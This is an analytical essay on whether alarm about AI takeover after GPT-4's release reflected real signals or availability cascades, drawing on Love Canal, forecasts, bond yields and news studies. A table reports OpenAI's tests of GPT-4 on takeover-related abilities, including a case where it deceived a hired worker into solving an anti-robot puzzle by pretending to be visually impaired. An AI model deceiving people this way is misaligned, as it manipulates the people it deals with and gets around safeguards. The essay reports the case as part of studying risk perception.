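Some people start cascades on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs. In 1989 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, announced that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children. The group planned for consumers to hear this so often, from so many outlets, that they could not avoid it. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. Kuran and Sunstein think that many such campaigners, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say, in part because their friends believe it too, and that a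 campaign can do good where people have been ignoring a real danger.

If alarm feeds on itself in this way, so does calm, and the same facts can support either. People who sound the alarm look silly when the first reports describe a minor leak, and people who urge patience look heartless when the reports describe a catastrophe. Economists say such a situation has several equilibria, or outcomes that sustain themselves once reached. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of nuclear power, which the French widely accepted and many Americans feared. They do not rule out that other differences between the two countries contributed.

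Cascade models also imply that a small shock can have a large effect. Imagine ten neighbours, one of whom will speak out unprompted, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second neighbour also waits for two people, the first speaks and nobody follows. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, yet an observer would think the first was terrified and the second content. A jump in public alarm in 2023 therefore need not reflect an equally large jump in what people had learned. The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because nobody knows how many others each person is waiting for until they have acted.

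### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls that the 1988 paper also uses, as an example of stigma. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with earth and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening.

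Lois Gibbs, a resident, read alarming newspaper stories about the site in June 1978 and began going door to door with a petition. The local health department responded with unexplained figures that meant nothing to residents. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who was fighting for re-election, agreed to move 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency too. Within days scientists were indicating that officials had overstated the danger. Some officials softened their language, but fear continued to grow, and anyone who questioned the frightening studies risked fierce criticism.

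In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Carter ordered another 700 families relocated the same month. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, at first with $1.6 billion over five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Reviewers eventually discredited the chromosome study, and follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the canal was ever a significant risk to anyone.

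Neighbours clearly did frighten one another, and some officials probably kept doubts to themselves, but signal value explains much of the story just as well. When the commissioner advised moving only pregnant women and children under two, Gibbs asked what the dump was going to do to the rest of them. She had inferred from an official act how bad the danger was and whether the officials were facing up to it. A belief can also be false without people having caught it from each other. Someone who read about the chromosome study in May 1980 was reacting to what looked like scientific evidence, though the study was flawed, and would have had reason to worry even if she had never met her neighbours.

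The evidence has other weaknesses as a test of their theory. Kuran and Sunstein say they picked cases that illustrate their mechanism. Their account draws heavily on Gibbs's memoir and on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist. They do not measure how many residents or officials privately disagreed with what they said in public, although the reputational part of the theory depends on such disagreement.

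Love Canal also fits poorly with the simpler cascade model, in which a modest piece of contrary evidence should get people thinking for themselves again. Scientists offered such evidence in 1978, and in 1980 a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious harm. Neither made much difference. Kuran and Sunstein can explain this, because social pressure keeps doubters quiet and people remember the first frightening figure they hear. But if a cascade may either collapse at the first good counter-argument or survive several official reviews, we can infer little from a belief's persistence about whether there was a cascade. Critics of the framework complain that it can fit any outcome, and a milder version of this criticism applies to cascade models as a group.

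### How far the cascade account reaches

Kuran and Sunstein say that a salient event generally sets off an availability cascade. Someone who thinks people copied their alarm from others in 2023 can therefore agree that GPT-4 mattered. The disagreement is over whether it mattered because of what it revealed or because it gave everyone the same thing to talk about.

A mass reaction is a cascade only if some people's fear frightens others, whose fear frightens more. If millions of people hear of an event and each independently decides that it shows a serious risk, there is no cascade, even if the government then passes a law. Kuran and Sunstein make this point about TWA flight 800, which crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. They believe that a fast cascade followed, in which officials who doubted that terrorists were responsible pretended to take the idea seriously. A sharp rise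 in worry after a well-publicised event is not enough on its own to show whether there was a cascade or many people reacted independently.

Cascades can also stay local. People trust different sources, so alarm may spread through one group but hardly reach another, or two groups may settle on opposite views. A cascade might stay entirely within a core of activists who share a political aim. AI researchers could in principle have had their own cascade without affecting the wider public. People who have a lot of information of their own may stay calm even when everyone around them is alarmed. For a cascade to spread, people also have to differ in how readily they respond, but not too much. If they all think each other's opinions are worthless, fear can't spread.

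The audience must also be receptive. Kuran and Sunstein thought Americans of the 1990s were much more likely to fear nuclear power than sugar, because giving up sugar would be obviously inconvenient. They say a risk's acceptability depends partly on trust in institutions, personal control and the benefits that come with the risk. Their table lists clear benefits among the conditions that make a risk less acceptable, but this looks like a slip, since they argue in the text that people accept X-rays and driving because the benefits are so obvious. They also concede that publicity does not always work. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, many gay men continued to take sexual risks despite saturation coverage. Kuran and Sunstein admit that they cannot say exactly why some cases depart from the pattern more than others.

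### Predictions that could separate the accounts

With these qualifications, the two accounts overlap a lot. A cascade can be one of the framework's mechanisms, since the framework has always included peer influence. Kasperson and colleagues noted in 1988 that people tend to believe a factual statement more after hearing it several times, especially from different sources, which is close to what the Alar campaigners were counting on. Cascade models, in turn, allow a well-informed leader to start the process. Both accounts also allow for the neglect of a serious danger, because people can reassure one another about it.

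The accounts can still differ over which factor has the largest effect. The table lists the observation that would favour one account or the other on each difference.

| Question | Counts for the framework | Counts for a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reaction depend on what an event reveals, or only on how visible it is? | Of two equally visible events, the more revealing one raises concern more | Concern follows the number of people who seem alarmed, whatever the event revealed |
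| What separates the groups that react from those that do not? | Trust, sense of control and expected benefit, even among people who know equally much | How little people know and whom they watch, even among people with equal trust |
| What do amplification stations do to the message? | They change its inferences, values and symbols, and different versions produce different reactions | They repeat it, and the number of repetitions matters more than the wording |
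| What do the best-informed people do? | They change their minds soon after the event, before others have reacted | They may speak first, but those who have not spoken hold still while the less informed follow |
| Does the conduct of institutions feed back into concern? | Concern rises or falls with how well they seem to be managing the risk | Official action raises concern by showing that officials are worried too |

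Visibility is the hardest of these to isolate, because revealing events usually get more coverage. A person who worries about AI simply because it is always on the news is using the availability heuristic, but she may not be copying anyone. So if visibility mattered and content did not, that would count against signal value without being evidence of a cascade. Finding evidence of a cascade would require varying how alarmed other people seem while keeping the news the same.

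Both accounts include trust, so their predictions about how groups divide differ partly in degree. In the petition model, residents differ only in the quality of their information and their place in the queue. Once Kuran and Sunstein add trust, they too predict that people will discount a source they suspect. Reassurances from a spokesman for chemical manufacturers, in their example, might even make listeners more afraid. A link between distrust and alarm is therefore weak evidence by itself for one account over the other. It is stronger evidence if it holds among people who know about equally much and have heard the same warnings.

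Only the simple model clearly predicts whether stations alter the message, because its residents see a bare choice with no wording to alter. Availability entrepreneurs select and interpret facts much as amplification stations do. HSE (2001), the British workplace safety regulator, found that the media actively interpret risk information, which is evidence against mechanical repetition but not against availability cascades. The same report criticised the framework for not fully and coherently explaining how a plural media affects people. Changes in wording matter to the comparison only if people who received different versions reacted differently.

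Among the best-informed people, the order of speaking does little to distinguish the two accounts, since an expert may speak first under either. An unchanged opinion does not help much either, because both accounts predict that a researcher who had expected a model as capable as GPT-4 would not change her mind. Better evidence would come from a well-informed person who had not been worried but changed her mind within days, before her colleagues had said anything in public. Few people record their opinions often enough to identify such cases.

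Institutions affect public concern in both the framework and cascade models, but in different ways. If people are judging the managers, as the framework suggests, an agency that visibly takes charge could calm those who trust it. In a pure cascade, people would take the same action as a sign that the agency was frightened too. Kuran and Sunstein focus more on how the public influences officials. A White House commission created in response to the crash of flight 800, for example, proposed extensive new airport security after 45 days. Both kinds of influence may operate at once.

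The reputational part of a cascade requires a separate check because it concerns the difference between what people say and what they think. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls. If the same kinds of people are much less alarmed in anonymous surveys than in open letters and speeches, some of the public alarm is probably insincere. If they are equally alarmed in both, concern for reputation is probably not sustaining the alarm at that moment. It could still have helped to create the alarm, since the fourth neighbour at the meeting was sincere.

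## What GPT-4 was taken to signal

Kasperson and colleagues define a risk event as an occurrence that manifests a risk and sends out signals about it. Their examples include accidents, discoveries of pollution, reports of exposure and "routine or unexpected releases". They presumably mean releases of hazardous material, such as radioactive gas from a reactor. OpenAI released a product that mostly did what its makers intended, so it is not obvious that the framework covers GPT-4.

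### Can a product launch be a risk event?

There is a good case that the launch of GPT-4 cannot count as a risk event. Many people in 2023 feared that some later system would escape human control, and GPT-4 did not manifest that risk the way a leak manifests the danger of a waste dump. Unlike an accident, which reveals that safeguards have failed, a successful launch shows that the engineers got something right. And if a launch counts as a risk event, then perhaps the launch of every new drug, aircraft and telephone does too, and the term no longer distinguishes some events from others.

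Kasperson and colleagues, however, write that signals arise from direct experience of a hazard or from information about it, so a signal does not require an accident. The first entry in their table of high-signal events is a scientific report about the ozone layer. Similarly, if a laboratory announced that it had made a bird flu virus that spreads easily among mammals, people would be right to think again about pandemics, even if nobody was ill and the experiment had gone to plan, because they would have learned that such a virus is possible.

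GPT-4 resembles the virus only if its abilities are relevant to whether a later system could be dangerous. So the concept seems to extend to a demonstration of capability if someone can say which capabilities make the hazard worse, and preferably said so before the demonstration. Such an account existed for AI takeover, since the seven characteristics Baum lists come from earlier theoretical work, much of it older than GPT-4.

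### What OpenAI had measured

Baum expresses the risk as roughly the probability that AI systems have enough of the first six characteristics to take over, multiplied by the probability that their goals would make the takeover a catastrophe. He cautions that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient, but they are still a useful checklist for assessing what OpenAI reported in March 2023.

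| Characteristic in Baum's list | What OpenAI reported about GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Increasing its own abilities, for instance by making copies of itself | The Alignment Research Center found early versions ineffective at copying themselves |
| Planning towards distant goals against opposition | The Center also found them ineffective at acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown |
| Manipulating people | In one test, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight |
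| Hacking | It could explain some flaws in short programs but did badly at writing code to exploit them |
| Inventing technology | It reworked some known biochemical compounds, but testers could not get it to design new ones |
| Doing economically productive work | OpenAI expected effects even on jobs that take years of training, such as legal services |
| Dangerous goals | The Center tested whether GPT-4 was able to gain power, which is a different matter from its goals |

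The exam scores, which OpenAI put in the opening lines of its report, have little to do with this list. At most, they are evidence that the model could do some paid work. The most relevant tests were largely reassuring, except for the vivid case of the hired worker. Judged only by OpenAI's measurements of danger, GPT-4 gave people fairly little reason to panic.

People who did become alarmed must therefore have been extrapolating, and OpenAI gave them two different grounds for doing so, one of which was predictability. Before GPT-4's training finished, the company recorded forecasts of how many short programming problems the model would solve, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

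The other ground was surprise. OpenAI also tried a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had tended to do worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend. A worried reader can use either result. If performance follows computing power, more capable systems will arrive roughly on schedule, and if it sometimes jumps, nobody knows what those systems will be able to do. This makes the signal hard to pin down, since it is difficult to think of a result on these tests that would have reassured someone determined to extrapolate. (A model that failed to improve would have done so.)

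In the system card, OpenAI wrote that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models, and it advised workers, policymakers and researchers not to focus too much on what current systems could do. It also wrote that the version on sale had improved on some limitations of the versions the Center tested, such as how much text they could handle at once.

OpenAI acted as several of the framework's stations at once. The 1988 paper lists the scientist who assesses a risk separately from the institution that manages it, but OpenAI made the product, organised the assessment, managed the risk and advertised the result. A reader could therefore take the same paragraph from OpenAI as a warning or as a boast.

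### The bar exam score, revised

GPT-4's bar exam result was probably the one that best conveyed its progress to outsiders. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) reported that an earlier OpenAI model could not pass the multiple-choice part. That model comfortably beat random guessing but trailed human candidates by about 17 percent. Three months later OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the whole exam with a score around the top tenth of candidates.

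The short gap between GPT-4's predecessor failing the test and GPT-4 passing it made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before researchers showed that its predecessor failed. The gap between the two results therefore partly reflected how quickly OpenAI disclosed its models.

The ranking did not hold up well either. A percentile depends on who else sits the exam, and many February candidates failed the previous July, so the same score ranks higher in February. In May 2023, Eric Martínez compared GPT-4's result with those of other groups. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of language models on the same exam, reports that he placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 45th among qualified lawyers. On the written parts, it ranked at only the 15th percentile among the lawyers.

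*Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on the use of language models in legal practice, objects that GPT-4 had probably seen past bar questions during training and that OpenAI did not say in its documentation whether it had checked. The second objection seems mistaken, because OpenAI did describe such a check for the exams it gave GPT-4.

Martínez's correction affects the two explanations differently. Signal value depends on how far an event changes what people expected, and GPT-4 still scored far higher than GPT-3.5, whatever its percentile rank. But for someone who had heard only that a machine now beat nine out of ten lawyers, the correction removed most of the surprise. In the simple cascade model, a modest disclosure like this can lead people to think for themselves again. The extinction statement appeared the same month, and there is no sign that the re-analysis deterred anyone. This is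 a weak test, however, because few of the people who were worried are likely to have read the re-analysis, and those who had may have had better reasons for worry than an exam.

### What the warnings inferred

The 1988 table pairs each kind of event with a message that people may take from it, and what was written in 2023 partly resembles its entries. One of the earliest documents was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, who had used an early version of GPT-4. The paper argued that one could reasonably regard the model as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad abilities at around the human level.

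This is closest to the table's report on the ozone layer, from which people may learn that "a new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged". But the ozone scientists reported damage to something everybody depends on, while the Microsoft researchers reported an achievement, which is bad news only to readers who already believe that general intelligence in machines is dangerous. The paper could lead those readers to expect the danger sooner, but it gave other readers little reason to think there was any danger.

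The pause letter cited the Microsoft paper and OpenAI's technical report as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and then asked what should follow. As Baum notes, it listed "loss of control of our civilization" alongside other possible harms. It also described developers as caught in a race to build systems that nobody, including them, could reliably control.

That matches the table's entry on contamination spreading from a waste site, which is taken to signal that the managers are not in control, but the evidence is different. At a leaking dump, the contamination has already left the site and anyone can test the water. The letter's organisers had no escaped system to point to, and inferred a lack of control from the speed of development and from how poorly anyone understood the models.

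The letter's use of GPT-4 is nonetheless close to a pure case of signal value. Its signatories asked for a halt only to the training of more powerful models, not for GPT-4 to be withdrawn. They were therefore treating GPT-4 as tolerable in itself, but as evidence that the next step might not be. Nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, because the company had withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

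The extinction statement is much poorer evidence of what GPT-4 signalled. It does not mention GPT-4 or give any reasons, which presumably made it easier for people whose reasons differed to sign. Its content again fits the ozone entry, but its signatories do not fit any entry in the table, because they included the heads of companies building the technology.

In the table, regulators lose people's trust by playing a risk down. Kasperson and colleagues did not consider how people would interpret managers who play one up. A listener might conclude that the managers were unusually honest, were admitting they had lost control, or were advertising. The framework allows all three interpretations and does not predict which one a given public will choose.

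Hinton's departure from Google resembles the table's entry on officials who resign on grounds of conscience. People are supposed to infer from such resignations that "the managers are concealing the risks" and are not to be trusted. Hinton did not accuse Google of concealing anything, and he wrote that the company had acted very responsibly. Some readers may have drawn the inference anyway, because they might wonder what his former colleagues were not saying if a famous researcher had to leave to speak freely.

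Hinton reported that he had changed his mind about when machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Signal value in the strict sense requires a change in expectations like this, and few of the others who were alarmed described one so plainly. His account is still a recollection, given in interviews after he had decided to warn people. He had also worked at Google, where he could have seen systems that the public had not, so GPT-4 may have been only part of his evidence.

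GPT-4 may have changed little for others. Baum cites a warning about takeover by language models that AI researcher Connor Leahy gave in 2021, two years before the release. Someone who already expected takeover may have spoken out more in 2023 without having learned much. The same may be true of some people who rejected the alarm. Besides Gebru and colleagues, Baum names Gary Marcus and Subbarao Kambhampati as critics of the concern about takeover.

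A public quarrel like this matches the table's entry on a scientific dispute, which may lead people to conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard. In the table's example, however, the experts disagree about whether a particular study is valid. Many of the critics could largely accept GPT-4's test results and still deny that they revealed anything about takeover. Those who suspected hype thought the launch was evidence mainly about the company.

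### What forecasters did

Written warnings show what people were willing to say under their own names. Forecasts are a partial check on them, since forecasters on a public platform build a record of accuracy. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate when or whether things will happen, more than 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test (convincing expert interrogators that it is human), have general abilities in robotics and do well on a set of knowledge tests. GPT-4 was evidence mainly about the knowledge tests. A forecaster who expected the robotics requirement to take longest could have found GPT-4 remarkable and still hardly changed her date.

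On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for this question. It would be more useful here to know how far the median moved in the days after 14 March 2023 compared with an ordinary fortnight, but no published analysis seems to isolate that.

A related question is whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the estimated probability of this rose steeply from January to June 2022 and again after the release of ChatGPT that November. By the autumn of 2023 it was consistently above 95 percent. The paper also measures how much the probability changed from 15 trading days before each of 30 model releases to 15 trading days after. These changes add up to roughly 29 percentage points, almost all from the releases of 2022 and 2023.

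The rise in early 2022 came before ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters, when most of the public had never used a chatbot, so these forecasters can't have been following the public alarm of 2023. That fits the idea that well-informed people react first to what they learn from the technology. They may still have copied one another, because Metaculus usually shows forecasters what the rest of the community thinks. This puts each of them in a position rather like that of the residents deciding whether to sign the petition.

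There are two other reasons for caution. An earlier forecast date does not necessarily indicate alarm, because a forecaster who predicts human-level AI by 2040 may welcome it. And by late 2023 the probability was already so high that it had little room to rise in response to further surprises.

### What investors did

Investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

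A bond's yield is the annual return that buyers get for lending. It should respond to beliefs about AI because those beliefs affect how much people want to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to put money aside now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people think either way, fewer want to lend and yields rise. In a simplified version of the model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the long-run interest rate is approximately

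*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the expected annual growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which they set at 2. The last term, *δ*, is the annual probability of an event after which owning bonds no longer matters, either because everyone is dead or because everything is free. The full model also subtracts a term for uncertainty about growth, but this turned out to explain little of what they found. If a release made investors think that the yearly risk of extinction had risen by 0.1 percentage points, the rate should rise by about 0.1 points.

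Yields fell instead. At some maturities they dropped by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points compared with 30 trading days before a release, and they stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. Taken literally, the model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or else lowered the annual chance of extinction or limitless plenty by 0.098 percentage points. These results don't suggest that the releases made investors more afraid of extinction.

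A change in the perceived chance of extinction cannot fully explain the movement in bond prices. Extinction would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one with the same maturity equally worthless, so if investors had revised only its probability, the two prices would have moved in proportion. Among bonds with nine years or more to run, ordinary ones became more expensive relative to protected ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

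Economists have offered several ways to reconcile falling yields with good news about AI. The gains might go to shareholders, leaving the people who buy safe bonds poorer and more eager to save. Rich households save more of their income, so a boom that enriches them could increase the supply of savings. Faster growth might make the US government a safer borrower, although the price of insurance against its default did not change much around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot settle the question with their data.

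They tested whether the falls could have been chance. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as there were releases, and counted how often these produced an equally extreme change. In another, they kept the real dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. The table gives p-values, adjusted for the number of different bonds they tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect.

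| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted bond data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted bond data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted bond data | 1.000 | 1.000 |

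For the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, the evidence for an effect is decent in the shorter window and weak in the longer one. For the other 13, there is no sign of an effect. In the shorter window, the further the forecast moved towards the present, the more the yield on ten-year bonds tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.50 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly). In the longer window, the correlation was only 0.15, which could easily be chance.

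This is the closest the financial evidence comes to supporting signal value. Almost every flagship release brings a more capable model and a lot of publicity, and the 13 that disappointed forecasters presumably did too. If capability or publicity were enough to move bond yields, those 13 should also have moved them. Investors seem to have responded when a model exceeded expectations.

The argument has a gap, though, because Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in forecasts over the same 15 days either side of each release. That change also reflects whatever else forecasters heard in that time, including other people's reactions. They controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the general tone of the news, but not for how much coverage each model received, and the releases that most impressed forecasters may also have been the most widely discussed.

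Yields tended to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi think that information leaked. This is easy to believe for GPT-4, since more than 50 outside experts had tested it and Bing's users were already talking to it. But a fall that begins before the news might have some other cause, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases after which forecasts moved earlier with other scheduled events, such as meetings of the US central bank and big technology conferences. The effect on long-dated bonds was still larger than chance would explain.

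These estimates are averages over many releases, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4 in particular. Bond prices can't give a clean figure for GPT-4 either, because other events fell within the shorter window around its release, which runs from 21 February to 4 April 2023. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March, and bank failures tend to send investors into government bonds, which lowers yields. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and the press began reporting the pause letter on 29 March. The bank's collapse would badly distort an estimate for GPT-4 alone, but it doesn't explain the average results, which changed little when any one date was left out.

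A related study, Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), suggests that investors care about more than how good a model is. It separates models that only their developer can run, such as GPT-4, from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yields fell around releases of the first kind and rose around releases of the second. That difference is hard to explain if investors were reacting only to progress in the technology. They may be judging who will profit from it or who will control it.

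### Other releases compared

ChatGPT and GPT-4 should make a good comparison because they drew attention for such different reasons. Millions of people used ChatGPT directly, while GPT-4 was the larger measured improvement but reached far fewer people under its own name. GPT-4 should therefore have produced the larger reaction if people were responding to measured capability, and ChatGPT if they were responding to publicity.

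The published evidence is not enough to rank them. The 2040 forecast rose for months after ChatGPT's release and kept rising after GPT-4's, and the bond study combines the two. The table shows how much other releases interfere with studying each model separately. It uses Andrews and Farboodi's list of dates, including the Meta and DeepSeek releases they added in a further check.

| Release | Other major releases within 30 trading days | Position in the bond study |
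|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | None | Included |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Claude 1, the same day; Meta's Llama, 12 trading days before; Google's Bard, 25 before | Included |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 2 trading days before; DeepSeek V3.1, 10 after; Grok 4, 21 before | Included, except in the test that shifts the bond data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Outside the study's dates | Not included |
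| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Outside the study's dates | Not included |

ChatGPT's release is the easiest of these events to isolate, and GPT-5's is perhaps the hardest. Any movement in early August 2025 could be a response to OpenAI's model or to Anthropic's, and a good result from one company might change how investors see the other. The test with shifted data also needs 199 trading days of bond prices after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out eight dates, including GPT-5's. Releases have also become more frequent, with six dates on their list in 2023 and sixteen in 2025, so investors and forecasters have less time to react to one model before the next appears.

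Search data could in principle measure publicity separately. An event study could compare searches for each model's name, searches for phrases such as "AI risk", and the change in forecasts. Many searches for GPT-4 but few for its dangers would suggest curiosity more than alarm. No such study seems to exist for GPT-4, and it would be hard to do well. Google's public figures show how popular a term is relative to its own peak, not how many people searched for it, and many people who wanted to read about GPT-4 probably typed "ChatGPT".

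There are no comparable estimates of bond yield movements for Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. The Metaculus median of October 2032 was recorded after Mythos Preview but before Astra, so it cannot reflect a reaction to Astra, and a single reading cannot show whether forecasts changed in response to Mythos Preview. Even with full data, Astra would be a different sort of test, because AI agents had taken part in real security incidents by September 2026. People who became more worried that month could have been responding to those incidents as well as to a demonstration of what a model could do.

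## What news coverage and online discussion did with the signal

Forecasters and bond traders are a small, well-informed part of the public. Most other people relied on newspapers, videos, forums and comment threads to learn what GPT-4 was and whether to worry about it. In the framework, these are all amplification stations, and each should alter the message in its own way, whereas a simple cascade only requires them to pass it on. These sources leave a large written record that researchers can sort and count.

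### What an unusual burst of coverage looks like

To judge whether press coverage of AI was excessive in the spring of 2023, we need to know how much would have been normal, which is hard to determine. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) developed a standard from 271,854 articles in 17 American news outlets. The articles end in July 2021, 20 months before GPT-4, but researchers can apply the same standard to later events.

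An article counted as risk news if it contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "harm", "threat" or "safety". Bryce and colleagues sorted the articles with a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and arranged the topics into seven categories, including health and technology. Within each category they looked for bursts in three steps:

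1. They counted articles per day and removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends.
2. They flagged days with abnormally many articles, which gave 237 days across the seven categories.
3. They kept a case only if at least two flagged days fell within 30 days, concerned the same subject, and had at least 15 stories each, or nearly one per outlet.

Only 14 events in more than 21 years met the standard, and five of those were parts of the COVID-19 pandemic. The others include the Iraq War, Hurricane Katrina and the global financial crisis. Coverage lasted 40 days on average, though it lasted two days for one event and 169 for another. The swine flu outbreak of 2009 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 did not qualify. The only technological event was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Huge thefts of data from companies such as Yahoo and Equifax caused only moderate rises in coverage.

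By this standard, the release of GPT-4 might not register at all. A launch-day story about exam scores could easily omit the word "risk", whereas any article that quoted the extinction statement would contain it. The pause letter reached the press 15 days after the release, so if both produced flagged days, the 30-day rule could merge them into one event. If coverage of AI grew steadily throughout 2023, the first step would also remove most of that growth as a trend, even though Bryce and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy coverage can amplify a risk without any single event triggering it.

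They call each burst of attention a "signal event", but signal value depends on what people learn, and a story can get heavy coverage for a month without teaching anyone much. They also call amplification "cascading" when a story spreads from one part of the news to others, as the pandemic spread from the health pages to business, schools and sport. That kind of spread is different from people copying one another's beliefs, so a burst that passed their test in 2023 would be consistent with either learning or copying.

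### The four attributes in the coverage of 2023

The framework's four attributes of information are volume, dispute, dramatization and symbolic connotation. All four appear in the coverage of chatbots, and Bareis collected many examples. He searched the *New York Times* for "ChatGPT" (97 articles), "LLM", short for large language model (46 articles), and "chatbot" (723 articles). After discarding duplicates and irrelevant results, he chose 86 articles and read them for recurring metaphors and storylines.

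The most dramatic story in his collection is probably the one that the journalist Kevin Roose published on 16 February 2023, about how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife for it. Bing was already running on GPT-4, so one of the strangest things the model did in public became news a month before its official release. A study that compared public opinion before and after the release would include the effect of Roose's story in its baseline.

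Much of the symbolism came from military metaphors. The *New York Times* wrote of an AI "arms race" in a headline on 3 February 2023 and again that December. According to Bareis, the newspaper favoured such language more than the company heads did. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the newspaper in an interview published on 31 March that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The newspaper, acting as a station, seems to have added a symbol that one of its sources disliked. The pause letter also described a race between developers, though, and the extinction statement compared the risk from AI with nuclear war.

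Experts also disagreed in public, though often about which danger deserved attention. Bareis argues that the open letters drew attention away from misinformation and from the power of the companies that own the models. Bryce and colleagues showed that one subject can crowd out another. They compared the number of articles on each subject over time and found that American coverage of opioids and women's health fell when the pandemic began. Bareis made no such comparison, so his claim is plausible but untested.

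His approach has other limits as an account of what the press did. He read a hand-picked sample from one newspaper, and he judged without a count that the frenzy peaked with the pause letter. He also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so calling the warnings hype assumes that they were overblown. Critics of the framework have complained that it assumes a correct level of concern, based on experts' estimates. He makes the same assumption but uses his own estimate instead.

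Volume is the easiest attribute to count, and some of the best figures come from South Korea. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 Korean news articles that mentioned generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The articles spanned 18 months, an average of about 103 a day. Coverage grew steadily, with sudden spikes.

### Korean news and the comments beneath it

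Kim and Jung applied the framework to two stations, the news and its readers. They collected articles from 115 outlets that appeared on Naver, South Korea's most popular web portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 comments by taking up to ten from each article, ranked by likes minus dislikes. Naver is a suitable source because 69 percent of Korean users get their news through search engines and aggregators, compared with an average of 33 percent across 46 countries.

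Kim and Jung split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences, dropped very short comments, and ran a topic model on each collection. The largest news topic was how businesses were responding to generative AI. Robots, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and the stock market also ranked high. Among the comments, the largest topic was short selling (betting that a share price will fall), followed by iPhones and Samsung's Galaxy phones. Kim and Jung describe the comments as dominated by negative themes, such as cryptocurrency losses and fake news, but the two largest topics suggest that many readers thought of AI mainly in terms of shares and gadgets.

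Topics alone do not show which risks people discussed. Kim and Jung therefore took a list of 22 risks of generative AI from an earlier study and measured how closely each topic resembled each risk. They converted the texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

cosine similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

Here *A* is the vector for a risk and *B* is the vector for a topic. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

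Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns hacking and one for how much it concerns jobs. If the definition of cybersecurity is (4, 1) and a news topic is (3, 3), their similarity is 15 / (√17 × √18), or about 0.86. If newspapers printed ten times as much in the same proportions, the topic would become (30, 30), but the similarity would still be 0.86 because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

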